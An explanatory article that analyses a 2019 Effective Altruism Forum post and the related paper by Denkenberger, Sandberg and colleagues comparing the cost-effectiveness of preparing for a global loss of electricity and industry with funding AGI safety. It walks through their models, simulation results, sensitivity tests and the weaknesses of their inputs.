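# Ross Tieman's 2019 EA Forum post comparing AGI safety with preparing for the loss of electricity and industry

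## What the post proposed and why it used AGI safety as the yardstick

Effective altruists try to work out where money or effort does the most good. Many of them worry most about existential risks, events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They have tended to prioritize AGI safety, work meant to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human tasks at least as well as people) go well for humanity. On 16 November 2019, Ross Tieman posted *AGI safety and losing electricity/industry resilience cost-effectiveness* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked readers to consider a cause much less popular than AGI safety, preparing for a catastrophe in which much of the world loses its electricity and, with it, its industry.

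Most of the post was a draft paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues. They argued that the first money spent on preparation would do more for the long-term future than further money for AGI safety, once AGI safety had received the roughly $3 billion they expected it to get. They also held that AGI safety is "more important" and should get more money in total. These claims are compatible because the first is about the effect of additional money, and almost none had yet been spent on preparation. Their models gave about 99% confidence in the first claim, but that figure doesn't account for doubt about the models themselves. An earlier wording said the result "can be said with 99%-100% confidence". A commenter objected that they could hardly mean that, and the text now attributes the number to the models.

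David Denkenberger, an engineer then at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed everyone after a catastrophe wrecks the food supply. ALLFED (2025) dates its founding to 2017. Tieman also worked at ALLFED, whose *Annual Report 2023* lists him as Research Associate and Data Coordinator. Anders Sandberg was at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Joshua Pearce, an engineer at Michigan Technological University and Aalto University, had written a book with Denkenberger on feeding the world after disasters. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main charities, funded the work, and Sandberg also had a European Research Council grant.

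By 2023 Sandberg and Pearce both sat on ALLFED's board of advisers, so all four authors had some tie to an organisation that does the kind of work they wanted funded. Denkenberger and colleagues partly addressed this concern in the draft. They acknowledged their association with the field, but said that two of them had also published on AGI safety and that one of their two sets of inputs drew on outside opinion.

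Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues published the paper, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, in the *European Journal of Futures Research* on 20 September 2021. In this version, they kept the headline results, added a scenario in which a pandemic brings down industry, and defended the comparison with AGI safety more fully.

### How the electricity could go

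The authors considered catastrophes that disable about a tenth of the world's industry and catastrophes that disable nearly all of it. Most of the causes they list can produce either, depending on scale.

Solar storms are the natural cause of electricity loss. The Carrington event of 1859 damaged telegraph lines, the only electrical infrastructure at the time, and people saw auroras as far south as Cuba and Jamaica. A similar storm today could disable grids at high latitudes, in regions that might account for 10% of global industry. Two much stronger storms seem to have struck in the last 2,000 years, so the authors inferred that a storm could cut off electricity worldwide.

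A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced when a nuclear weapon explodes far above the ground, could do the same over part of a continent. Several pulses, set off by terrorists or in a world war, could do it globally. Cruder attacks also work. In 2013 a sniper disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation, and the repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. Large transformers are hard to move and source, and a custom replacement can take months or years to arrive. Attackers can also get in through the control systems, which increasingly depend on the internet; a computer virus appears to have caused a power cut in Ukraine. The authors also considered the possibility that people would deliberately switch off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AGI.

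Later ALLFED work weakens the case for solar storms as a cause on this list. ALLFED (2024) summarised a study in which Morgan Rivers, Łukasz Gajewski and Denkenberger himself modelled how storm-driven currents overheat high-voltage transformers. They estimated that a severe storm could cause catastrophic electricity loss for up to 1% of the people of Europe and North America, and they concluded that a global catastrophe was very unlikely. If that holds, the case for a global loss rests mostly on attack, war and pandemic. Those causes are harder to quantify, and the authors knew of no quantitative estimate for multiple pulses, a global cyber attack or a pandemic that halts industry. War may well be worse than a solar storm. In another study that ALLFED lists, Simon Blouin and colleagues modelled a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The bombs could destroy 3% of the world's industrial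 infrastructure, and broken supply chains could then cut global industrial output by as much as 25%.

The pandemic scenario that Denkenberger and colleagues added in 2021 is the clearest account of how one failure leads to the next:

1. Workers at electricity utilities fall ill, die, go into quarantine or stay home out of fear.
2. Storms damage parts of the grid, as they always do, but too few people remain to make quick repairs, and small blackouts pile up.
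3. Supply and demand drift out of balance, power stations shut themselves off to avoid damage, and there is not enough staff to restart them.
4. The large blackout that follows stops telephones, the internet, water utilities, and oil and gas extraction.
5. Without fuel and communications, nobody can deliver the spare parts that would repair the grid.

At that point people in cities have no tap water and no food coming in. The authors expected unrest, mass migration and a splintering into ever smaller groups. The world stores only a few months of food, which would probably run out before anyone restored industry, and modern harvests depend on industrial fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. ALLFED's *Annual Report 2023* describes a later estimate by ALLFED researchers that yields of four staple crops would fall by 15% to 48%, depending on the crop, the region and whether farmers still had stocks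 to draw on.

The authors did not think famine was inevitable. By their figures, farmers could feed everyone even at pre-industrial yields of about 1.3 dry tons per hectare. Two problems shaped the package. Much of the difficulty would be getting food from where it grows to where people live without working trucks, and hardly anyone would know what to do.

### What the money would buy

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that preparation would cost roughly $30 million. The item they described in the most detail is a shortwave radio network costing about $5 million. It would have ten large two-way stations with backup power that could transmit across oceans, and 4,000 smaller receive-only units. A receiver connected to a laptop and printer could print broadcasts. About 80% of the world's population would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's travel without a motor. The equipment's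 keepers would leave it disconnected from the grid to protect it from an electromagnetic pulse.

The first broadcast would tell people that a plan exists and that they need not panic, and instructions would follow. The stations would have no way to learn whether the advice was working until operators had gathered enough undamaged equipment for two-way contact between cities. Over shorter distances, the authors considered horses, smoke signals and heliographs (which flash sunlight off a mirror) sufficient. Their radio cost estimate ignores the world's amateur radio operators, perhaps 1.5 million of whom have shortwave stations, so it is on the high side in that respect.

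The instructions themselves would cover, among other things:

- **Water:** filling bathtubs while the water towers still hold some, then treating water with bleach, sunlight or boiling.
- **Transport:** converting a car or light truck so that cattle or horses can pull it.
- **Farming:** making hand tools and animal-drawn tools from scrap, planting more legumes and potatoes, using wood ash as fertiliser, and clearing forest by stripping a ring of bark from each tree, letting it dry and burning it.
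- **Heat:** building wood stoves and keeping warm without a grid.

The authors wanted all the instructions tested on "realistically untrained people" and rewritten based on the results. That is the right test, since many readers would be office workers who have never harnessed an ox.

Government plans make up the rest. They would set out where people from cities would go for shelter, water and food, and the receiving regions would have to agree beforehand. The authors thought this planning might cost about as much as planning for food without sunlight, which Denkenberger and Pearce had put at $1 million to $30 million. The $30 million total is rough because it includes such a wide range. Sandberg's estimate averaged $50 million, and the post's summary gives about $40 million.

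Hardening the US grid alone against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost around $20 billion, more than 600 times as much as the package. The authors put the global cost at about $100 billion, not including protection from cyber attack. Hardening is meant to prevent the loss of electricity, while the package would help people survive it. The authors agreed that prevention would be better, but they doubted that anyone would pay for it soon and wanted a fallback in case it failed.

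### What exists so far

In 2019 the authors counted less than $100,000 of direct spending on the problem, mostly volunteer time. ALLFED has since built and studied several pieces of the package, but there is no sign that the radio network has been built. An undated ALLFED outline by Rivers describes a preliminary design with about a dozen central stations, several hundred two-way sets and a few thousand receivers. Construction and shipping would cost $2 million to $10 million, close to the original figure, but the outline's estimate of total costs is in the tens to hundreds of millions, and the upper end exceeds the cost of the whole 2019 package. ALLFED (2023) was still seeking money to design a backup communication system, perhaps a satellite that could reach mobile phones directly, and it listed no finished network in its 2024 and 2025 reviews.

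The hardware work has gone better. ALLFED researchers built a bicycle-powered wood chipper to supply fuel for vehicles that run on wood gas. Another team turned an electric oven into a wood stove, which ALLFED reported gave 5.4 kilowatts of useful heat at 68% efficiency. Tieman helped write a 2024 model of how food supplies shrink during a long power cut, and ALLFED drew up a blueprint that year for keeping vital industries running in an extreme pandemic. These are prototypes and studies, and ALLFED's reviews describe no trial in which untrained people followed the instructions and no government that had adopted a full plan for life without industry.

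Money is part of the explanation. ALLFED halved its budget in 2025 after its main funder cut back. In an emergency appeal for $800,000, ALLFED noted that funding priorities were shifting toward AI safety, the cause that the 2019 post had compared with preparing for the loss of electricity and industry.

### Why AGI safety was the yardstick

The authors chose AGI safety because the people they hoped to persuade already ranked it first. The existential-risk community generally gave asteroids, climate change and pandemics lower priority, so a favorable comparison with one of those would have been less informative to its donors. In 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues added that philanthropies close to that community gave more money to AGI safety than to work on any other existential risk, although biosecurity received more overall.

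The comparison with AGI safety also helped because the model's units are hard to interpret. It measures benefits as a share of humanity's far future potential, meaning the value humanity's long-term future could have. A dollar might buy something like a trillionth of that, and hardly anyone can tell whether that is good value. Comparing it with another cause in the same units at least gives a ranking.

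Using AGI safety as the yardstick limits the post's audience. A finance minister who gives AGI safety little weight learns little from hearing that radios are a better use of money. For a donor who already funds AGI safety, the comparison is demanding, and preparation could be a worse use of money than AGI safety and still deserve funding.

How much good a dollar does also depends on how much has already been spent. Suppose a village has no first-aid kit. The first $100 buys one and prevents ten days of illness a year, and the second $100 buys a spare and prevents two more. The average is six days per $100, but the marginal benefit, meaning what the latest $100 added, is two. Suppose a large hospital nearby can prevent four days with its next $100. That is a better use of $100 than the village's spare kit but a worse one than its first, even though the hospital does far more good overall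 and should have a much larger budget.

Preparing for the loss of electricity and industry had received almost no funding, so the authors expected the first dollars spent on it to do the most good. They compared it with the value of one more dollar for AGI safety after the first $3 billion. They were about 99% confident that the next dollar would do more good if spent on preparation, but because returns diminish, their confidence fell to between 50% and 88% for the last dollar of the preparation package.

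## How the model reaches its result

The authors valued preparation by estimating what share of humanity's far future potential each dollar would protect. The core of the calculation fits on one line:

*benefit per dollar = chance of the catastrophe per year × years the preparation stays useful × share of far future potential lost × share of that loss averted ÷ cost*

The model has two versions with different inputs. Model 1 uses mostly Denkenberger's estimates and a poll at an effective altruism conference, and Model 2 uses Sandberg's estimates.

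In Sandberg's average estimates, a global loss of industry has a 0.09% chance of happening each year and preparation stays useful for 20 years, which gives a 1.8% chance that it is ever needed. The catastrophe would reduce humanity's far future potential by 7%, and preparation would avert 3% of that loss, or 0.21% of the total potential. Multiplying 1.8% by 0.21% gives about 0.004%, and dividing that by a cost of $50 million gives about 0.8 trillionths of humanity's far future potential per dollar.

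The same sum works for catastrophes that disable a tenth of the world's industry, and each model adds the two results together. With the average inputs it comes out like this:

| Model and catastrophe | Chance per year | Years | Potential lost | Loss averted | Cost | Trillionths per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, global loss | 0.3% | 25 | 16% | 40% | $30m | 160 |
| Model 1, 10% loss | 3% | 25 | 13% | 12% | $30m | 390 |
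| Model 2, global loss | 0.09% | 20 | 7% | 3% | $50m | 0.8 |
| Model 2, 10% loss | 0.4% | 20 | 0.03% | 5% | $50m | 0.02 |

Model 1's estimate is hundreds of times higher than Model 2's. For a global loss, the models differ most in the share averted, which is 40% in Model 1 and 3% in Model 2. They also differ on the smaller catastrophes, which account for more than half of Model 1's total and almost none of Model 2's.

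One number in the table differs from the published text. Denkenberger and colleagues give 0.4% as Sandberg's average for the potential lost in a 10% catastrophe, but his range is only 0.001% to 0.1%, which implies an average near 0.03%. The 0.4% is probably an error, since 0.03% also fits their statement that, in Model 2, preparing for the smaller catastrophes is about 30 times less cost-effective than preparing for global loss.

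The authors also published the gain from having the preparation in place one year sooner, which is 0.07% of far future potential in Model 1 and 0.00017% in Model 2. Multiplying the yearly chance, the loss and the share averted from the table gives almost exactly those values, so the one-line formula captures what the models compute. The full version adds a few small corrections, including one for moral hazard (people might take less care to protect the grid if they know a backup plan exists). The authors set the average of this correction at zero because a backup plan might also deter terrorists who want to destroy civilization.

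### Why the authors ran a simulation

Averages don't show how unsure the authors were. Sandberg's 5th to 95th percentile range for the cost ran from $5 million to $150 million, meaning he thought there was a 90% chance that the true cost was in that range. The authors therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its range and calculates the benefit per dollar. They repeated this 32,000 times to get a spread of answers. They also built the models in two programs, and the results agreed. This makes a software error unlikely, but it isn't evidence that the inputs are right.

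Most of the inputs follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The values can't fall below zero and have a long tail on the high end. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) defended this choice in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, a companion paper that uses the same method for catastrophes that block the sun. They argued that lognormals are common in physical systems and suit quantities that come from multiplying other quantities together.

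The mean of the simulated answers is higher than the figure from multiplying averages, mainly because the model divides by cost. Suppose the package is equally likely to cost $10 million or $90 million. The average cost is $50 million, but the average benefit per dollar is what a cost of $18 million would give, because most of that average comes from the $10 million case. Similarly, Sandberg's range has an average of about $47 million, but averaging the benefit per dollar across it gives the same result as a fixed cost of about $16 million. This raises Model 2's mean from 0.8 trillionths per dollar to about 2.

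The ranges between the 5th and 95th percentiles are very wide. The average benefit per dollar for the whole package ranges from 0.4 to 3,000 trillionths in Model 1 and from 0.1 to 8 trillionths in Model 2. The benefit per dollar for AGI safety beyond the first $3 billion ranges from 0.008 to 5 trillionths.

In Model 1, a small number of very favorable runs raise the mean, and some of those runs may not make sense. For the smaller catastrophes, the upper ends of the inputs are a 10% chance a year, 50 useful years and a loss of 40% of far future potential per catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give five catastrophes and a loss of 200% of far future potential. Draws that extreme are rare, but a plain product of the inputs doesn't cap the loss at 100%.

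### From the average dollar to the next one

All these figures for preparation are averages over the whole package, while the post's main claim is about the next dollar. To convert the averages, the authors assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Each doubling of the total then does the same amount of good, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 achieves as much as going from $10 million to $20 million.

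Let the value of one more dollar be k/x, where x is the total so far in millions of dollars.

1. The authors put past spending at just under $0.1 million, so the next dollar is worth k/0.1, or 10k.
2. Spending a further $30 million takes the total to $30.1 million. Adding up k/x along the way gives k × ln(30.1/0.1), or about 5.7k. Spread over $30 million, that is an average of 0.19k.
3. The last dollar is worth k/30.1, or about 0.033k.

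The next dollar is therefore worth about 50 times the average dollar, and the last about a sixth of it. For Model 2, with its $50 million package, the authors give 70 times and a sixth. (The same derivation gives about 80, a difference too small to matter here.)

The assumption comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015). Cotton-Barratt predicted logarithmic returns for fields with many unrelated problems, such as research or lobbying, provided the problems are one-off and not too similar to each other. He cited data on drug approvals and industrial experience in support.

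Preparation only partly fits this. Writing and testing instructions for water, stoves, ploughs and carts looks like a set of separate problems, some much cheaper to solve than others. The radio network is closer to a single purchase, so the first few thousand dollars toward a transmitter that can reach across an ocean buy nothing usable.

The authors' case is helped by their concrete idea of how to spend the first dollars. Someone could collect existing instructions for making hand tools and animal-drawn tools, then give them to a few governments and to people who own disconnected shortwave radios with backup power. This would cost very little, and a few informed people might make a real difference in their own communities.

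### The results

Each model gives two comparisons with AGI safety. The ratio is preparation's mean benefit per dollar divided by AGI safety's. The confidence is the share of runs in which preparation has the higher benefit per dollar.

| Dollar spent on preparation | Model 1 ratio | Model 1 confidence | Model 2 ratio | Model 2 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 5,000 | 99+% | 20 | 99% |
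| Average dollar | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Last dollar | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

The models agree about the next dollar. On the ratios, they disagree about the package as a whole, which is 100 times as good as AGI safety in Model 1 and a fifth as good in Model 2. Denkenberger and colleagues suggested using some of the early money to find out whether the rest is worth spending, and with results this far apart that seems sensible. (ALLFED's web summary of the 2021 paper by Denkenberger and colleagues attaches the range of 50% to 88% to the average dollar. It belongs to the last dollar, and the range for the average is 76% to 95%.)

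In Model 2's middle row, preparation does a fifth as much good as AGI safety on average, yet it does more good three times out of four. This is possible because AGI safety gives a modest benefit in most of the model's runs and an enormous one in a few. The same thing happens with two tickets if one always pays $1 and the other pays $100 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. The second pays $5 on average, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.2, but the first pays more 95% of the time.

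A donor who wants to do the most good in expectation should use the ratio rather than the confidence, since a large enough benefit makes up for being unlikely. Denkenberger and colleagues thought the confidences were probably more robust, because the ratios depend so heavily on how uncertain each side is. They have a point about robustness, but a confidence of 76% doesn't measure how much is at stake in the other 24%, which holds most of the expected value in Model 2.

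The published ranges are enough to check the confidences without rerunning the simulation. If the two cost-effectiveness estimates are independent and lognormally distributed, the chance that preparation is more cost-effective than AGI safety depends only on the distance between their medians and the spread of each. For Model 2, this gives about 99% for the next dollar, 74% for the average dollar and 45% for the last dollar. For Model 1, it gives more than 99%, 94% and 84%. All six are within five percentage points of the published figures.

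The ratios don't pass the same check. A lognormal with AGI safety's published range would have a mean of about 1.4 trillionths per dollar, and Model 2's ratio for the average dollar would then be about 1.6, slightly in favor of preparation. The published ratio of 0.2 requires a mean near 11 trillionths, which is above AGI safety's own 95th percentile. Model 1's ratios imply about the same mean, so a typing error is unlikely. A few extreme runs of the AGI safety submodel probably account for most of its mean. A possible cause appears in the 2022 companion paper, whose version of the submodel divides by the future number of safety researchers and draws that number from a bell curve that reaches down to zero. An occasional draw near zero would produce a gigantic benefit. Whatever the cause, Model 2's result against the whole package depends on the top few percent of AGI safety runs.

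The 99% figure for the next dollar is more robust in that respect, but it depends on the $100,000 figure. The authors acknowledged that other people had already done relevant work worth perhaps tens of millions of dollars, for example on farming with fewer industrial inputs and on open blueprints for essential machines. They counted this work as relevant to the last dollar but not to the first, because the cheapest and most valuable steps had not yet been taken.

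Suppose that is too generous and $1 million of the earlier work should count. If the average value of the package stays the same, Model 2's next dollar is worth about 13 times the average instead of 70 or 80, and the confidence drops to about 96%. With $10 million, the next dollar is worth less than three times the average, the confidence is about 86%, and the ratio falls below one, which favors AGI safety. So Model 2's claim about the next dollar depends on there having been as little earlier work as the authors said.

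### How much it takes to reverse the result

The input that mattered most in Model 1 was the share of far future potential lost in a 10% catastrophe, closely followed by the share lost in a global one. In Model 2 it was the cost.

They then set inputs to their pessimistic ends (the 5th or 95th percentile, whichever was worse for preparation), adding more until the ratio for the next dollar fell below one. In Model 1, this took seven inputs, nearly everything in the formula: the cost, the useful life, both yearly chances, both losses, and the share averted in a 10% catastrophe. The ratio fell from 5,000 to 0.72. In Model 2, it took four, all for the global catastrophe: the cost, the useful life, the yearly chance, and the share averted. The ratio fell from 20 to 0.64.

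The published list of Model 2's four unfavorable values appears to contain a misprint. It gives the cost as $5 million, the low end of Sandberg's range, which would favor preparation. With that cost and the other three changes, the ratio would fall only to about 4. With $150 million, the high end, it falls to about 0.7, close to the published 0.64. The matching test by Denkenberger and colleagues in the companion paper also uses the high end. So the authors probably ran the test correctly and printed the wrong number.

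The test is useful because it rules out the worry that the whole result depends on one optimistic guess. But the authors varied only the preparation side, not the AGI safety submodel, which they had adapted from earlier work. In Model 2, the result would also reverse if that submodel understated AGI safety's mean benefit by a factor of 20. That is a large error, but the submodel's own range for AGI safety covers a factor of about 600.

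The test also covered only the ratios. In 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged this and added that fewer pessimistic inputs would push Model 2's confidence below 50%. But Model 2's confidence seems harder to reverse than its ratio, because the average dollar spent on preparation already has a ratio of 0.2 and is still more cost-effective than AGI safety in 76% of runs. By the lognormal method, the next dollar spent on preparation would still be more cost-effective in roughly 80% of runs with all four inputs at their pessimistic ends.

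### A shorter argument for the same conclusion

Tieman had also posted the draft on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI risk. A commenter there thought the authors should have stated the basic argument more plainly, and offered a version without a simulation. The commenter argued that if people are willing to spend $3 billion on AGI safety, they must think the world is worth at least that much. Preparing for a global loss of industry, which the commenter gave a 1% chance of saving the world, is then worth at least $30 million. If each additional million spent on AGI safety also does less good than the last, some of the money should go to preparation instead. One of the authors welcomed this as a compact argument for funding work on catastrophes besides AI.

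The $3 billion is a conservative lower bound on what the world is worth to donors, because nobody expects that sum to save the world for certain. If donors thought it would raise the chance by one percentage point, paying it would imply that the world is worth at least $300 billion to them.

The 1% is a much less conservative assumption. In Model 1, preparation protects 0.07% of far future potential a year for 25 years, or nearly 2% in total, so the commenter's figure is if anything a little low. In Model 2, it protects 0.00017% a year for 20 years, or about 0.003% in total, which is roughly 1/300 of the commenter's figure. Even with the world valued at $300 billion, that protection is worth about $10 million, a fifth of what Sandberg expected the package to cost. Under logarithmic returns, it would still justify spending about the first $1.6 million.

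## How far the judged inputs can be trusted

One early commenter on Tieman's post could not see the inputs because the figures would not load and the links to the models were broken. The same commenter objected to the phrase "99%-100% confidence". An author replied that nobody can be 100% sure of anything but that the software rounds up, and offered to write "99-99+%" and call it a model result. The commenter accepted this, as long as readers could tell that the number was not the authors' "considered belief".

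Denkenberger and colleagues reworded the post accordingly, but they partly returned to the old wording in the 2022 companion paper on food. There they wrote "It can be said with 98%-99% confidence" after a clause limiting the claim to the uncertainty within the models.

How far readers should trust the confidence figures depends largely on the inputs, and nearly all of them are somebody's judgement. These are the ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

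| Input | Model 1 | Source for Model 1 | Model 2 (Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential lost, global loss | 3% to 30% | Conference poll | 5% to 10% |
| Potential lost, 10% loss | 0.03% to 40% | Survey about food | 0.001% to 0.1% |
| Loss averted, global loss | average of 40% | Worked out from the poll | 1% to 5% |
| Loss averted, 10% loss | 3% to 30% | Authors' judgement | 2% to 10% |
| Chance per year, global loss | 0.01% to 1% | Authors' judgement | 0.05% to 0.15% |
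| Chance per year, 10% loss | 0.1% to 10% | Authors' judgement | 0.1% to 1% |
| Useful life | 10 to 50 years | Authors' judgement | 5 to 50 years |
| Cost | $10m to $70m | Authors' judgement | $5m to $150m |

### The conference poll

The poll took place at Effective Altruism Global 2018 in San Francisco. The audience heard a presentation and then estimated how much a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's far future potential, first with current preparation and then after about $30 million of spending. When a commenter asked where the post's figures for lost potential came from, Tieman called the poll a survey of existential risk researchers. That overstates the respondents' expertise, because in the 2021 paper Denkenberger and colleagues describe a conference audience in which people with knowledge of existential risk were well represented.

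People chose from four ranges: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. The authors replaced each answer with roughly the geometric mean of its range, so the half of respondents who chose the top range each went into the model as 30%. An expected loss of 12% therefore counts the same as one of 90%. If the people in the top range meant 15% on average, the poll's mean would fall from 16% to about 9%, and if they meant 60% it would rise to about 31%. Either change is about a factor of two, which hardly matters next to a ratio of 5,000.

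The coding distorts the share of the loss that preparation would avert even more. The poll didn't ask for that share, so the authors calculated it from people's estimates of the loss with and without the spending. If someone thought preparation would cut the loss from 50% to 20%, both answers fell in the top range and counted as no benefit, while a cut from 12% to 9% crossed into a lower range and counted as a drop from 30% to 3%. The average of 40% therefore mostly reflects how many people changed ranges.

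The people giving estimates may also have been estimating different things. A 10% loss of potential could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it or the certain loss of a tenth. The model treats these as equal, but people answering a poll might not. One commenter on the post asked how a percentage loss of far future potential relates to existential risk, and nobody replied.

### The figure borrowed from a food survey

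The conference poll covered only global loss. For the potential lost in a 10% catastrophe, the most influential input in Model 1, the authors used a survey about catastrophes that suddenly cut the world's agricultural output by a tenth. Its examples were a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and the volcanic eruption that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816.

ALLFED sent this survey to 32 researchers of global catastrophes, and eight answered. As Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge in the companion paper, the eight included two of the authors and four people affiliated with ALLFED, so at most half were outsiders. The authors expected people at ALLFED to overstate the harm from catastrophes and understate their own uncertainty. They also thought the volunteers might have guessed the survey's purpose and answered accordingly. Respondents rated their confidence in each answer from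 1 to 10, but the model doesn't use these ratings.

The mean answer was 13%. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is about 1%, so a few high answers probably account for most of the mean.

The authors borrowed the figure because some 10% losses of industry would also cut food production by about a tenth. They weaken this argument by noting that if the catastrophe hit mostly rich countries, people there would have to eat an almost vegan diet, so far less grain would go to animals and demand for food could fall by as much as supply. The borrowed figure also fits poorly with the poll, since it makes losing a tenth of the world's industry nearly as harmful (13%) as losing almost all of it (16%).

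The other half of the comparison gives a stronger reason to distrust it. A 3% annual chance of losing 13% of humanity's potential is an expected loss of 0.39% a year, which compounds to about a third over a century. Yet the AGI safety submodel in the companion paper puts existential risk from all causes at 16% for the next century. The smaller industrial catastrophes alone would account for about twice that much, so the two estimates are consistent only if the danger from those catastrophes passes within a few decades.

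If the 10% catastrophes are given no weight, Model 1's average benefit falls by about 70%, and the ratio for the next dollar drops from 5,000 to about 1,500. Also replacing the poll's 40% with Sandberg's 3% lowers that ratio to about 100. With both changes, the case for the next dollar still holds easily, but the case for the whole package barely holds because its ratio falls from 100 to about 2.

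### The yearly chances and Sandberg's estimates

The authors had some published evidence on the chance of a catastrophe, but it conflicts. One estimate puts the chance of a solar storm the size of the Carrington event at about 0.033% a year. Another puts the chance of a flare 20 times as powerful at 0.1% a year, and a third implies that Carrington-sized storms come less than a century apart. The authors also cite a 1.7% chance per year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and they treat that figure as a rough guide to the danger from electromagnetic pulses.

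Model 1's 3% a year for a 10% loss implies one such catastrophe about every 33 years. The world seems to have had none since 1945, and at 3% a year the chance of going 74 years without one is only about one in ten. The companion paper corrected for this kind of record when estimating the risk of accidental nuclear war, lowering its figure from about 2% a year to below 0.8% after taking account of 47 years without one. The same correction would lower the average of Model 1's range for a 10% loss from 3% to roughly 0.6%, close to Sandberg's 0.4%. Cyber attack became a threat only after 1945, so the decades without a catastrophe are weaker evidence about that cause.

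Sandberg's inputs avoid the problems of the poll and the food survey, but they are one person's opinion, and some of his ranges are very narrow. He was 90% sure that a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's potential by between 5% and 10%, though few people could claim to know the consequences of an unprecedented collapse to within a factor of two.

The narrowness of his range for that loss matters little. If the range ran from 0.7% to 70% around the same midpoint, the confidence for the next dollar would fall only from 99% to about 98%, by the lognormal method that reproduces the published results. A wrong midpoint would lower the confidence more, to about 93% if the true loss were a tenth of his estimate.

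The authors cited Model 1's outside opinions as a reason to think their results representative, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Outside opinions supply only three of the eight inputs in the table. They come from an audience that had just heard a presentation and from a survey in which ALLFED's own people made up at least half of the respondents. Asking people with no connection to ALLFED for all eight inputs would be a better test.

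### The AGI safety submodel

The AGI half of the comparison goes back to the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer research group that spent January to May 2017 deciding where to give £10,000. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute, had developed part of the AGI half. Lagerros and Sittler, who ran the project, report in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* that four of the nine team members dropped out. The team built its quantitative models in the last few weeks and settled the final inputs in a session of about six hours. Lagerros and Sittler considered the models the project's best product, but also "extremely speculative".

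The version in the companion paper works like this:

1. AGI destroys an average of about 5% of humanity's potential. This combines two estimates, one of them a 16% total existential risk multiplied by AGI's share of 26%, and the other a direct guess of 8%.
2. Doubling all the work on AGI safety would avert 3% of the bad outcomes.
3. About 500 researchers will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. One more researcher therefore averts about 3%/500, multiplied by 1.4 because returns diminish and the first of 500 extra researchers does more than the average one.
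4. Each new researcher draws in others, for a total of 2.3.
5. A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

Multiplying these together gives about 1.7 trillionths of humanity's potential per dollar. The assumed $3 billion also follows from these numbers, as the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each.

Denkenberger and colleagues had raised the cost of a researcher in the Oxford model, dropped one of its methods of calculation, and looked at the value of an additional researcher instead of an average one. Together with some better-behaved distributions, these changes roughly doubled the estimated benefit of AGI safety and made the estimate much more uncertain. The changes favored the rival cause, which counts against any suspicion that the authors biased the model toward their own.

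The sensitivity tests left out the AGI safety submodel because the Oxford group had already discussed its uncertainties, but this was still a serious gap. The submodel's second step is as much a guess as anything on the preparation side. Its range runs from 0.1% to 10%, and people who work on AGI safety disagree about it strongly. The first step is no more certain. Someone might think that AGI has a 30% chance of ruining the future and that doubling the work on safety would avert 10% of the bad outcomes. Neither view is unusual among people who worry about AI, and together they make AGI safety about 18 times as valuable as the submodel's estimate. That is roughly enough to cancel Model 2's ratio of 20 for the next dollar, but not Model 1's ratio of 5,000.

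The authors also used the same submodel to compare preparation for sun-blocking catastrophes, and an earlier post, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, used an older model of AGI safety. AGI safety is the worse use of the next dollar in both the food and electricity results, but an error in the shared submodel would affect both.

### If AGI arrives soon

In 2019 it was reasonable to suppose that a radio network might stay useful for 20 years. Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

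This matters because, as noted in the companion paper, AGI would shorten the time during which preparing for other catastrophes is useful, either by destroying humanity or by providing far better technology for surviving them.

The authors never tested a very short useful life, but the lognormal method shows roughly what it would do. Cut Model 2's 20 years to 2 and leave the AGI side alone:

| Dollar spent on preparation (Model 2) | Confidence at 20 years | Confidence at 2 years | Ratio at 20 years | Ratio at 2 years |
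|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 99% | 93% | 20 | 2 |
| Average dollar | 74% | 37% | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The next dollar still does more good spent on preparation than on AGI safety, but this holds for only a small amount of further spending. Under logarithmic returns, a ratio of 20 justifies spending until the total reaches about $2 million, while a ratio of 2 justifies only about $100,000 more than people had already spent by 2019. That would pay for collecting and distributing some instructions, but not for any of the large radio stations. In Model 1, cutting 25 years to 2 leaves the confidence that preparation is the better use of money at about 97% for the next dollar and 78% for the average one.

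Two years is a pessimistic assumption, because transformers would stay vulnerable after AGI arrived until somebody protected or replaced them, and because the forecast could be wrong. A donor who gives even odds to 2 years and 20 years should use the average of 11, which only about halves the value of preparation.

The AGI side would also change, in both directions. If AGI comes soon, less money will have gone into AGI safety by then, so each further dollar should do more. If $1 billion had been spent instead of $3 billion, logarithmic returns would triple the value of the next dollar. Combined with the two-year life, that would lower Model 2's ratio for the next dollar to about 0.7, below one, although the confidence would still be about 84%. But a researcher hired today would have only two years to contribute, rather than a career, and little time to draw in others. The submodel can't represent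 this because it uses the cost of whole careers.

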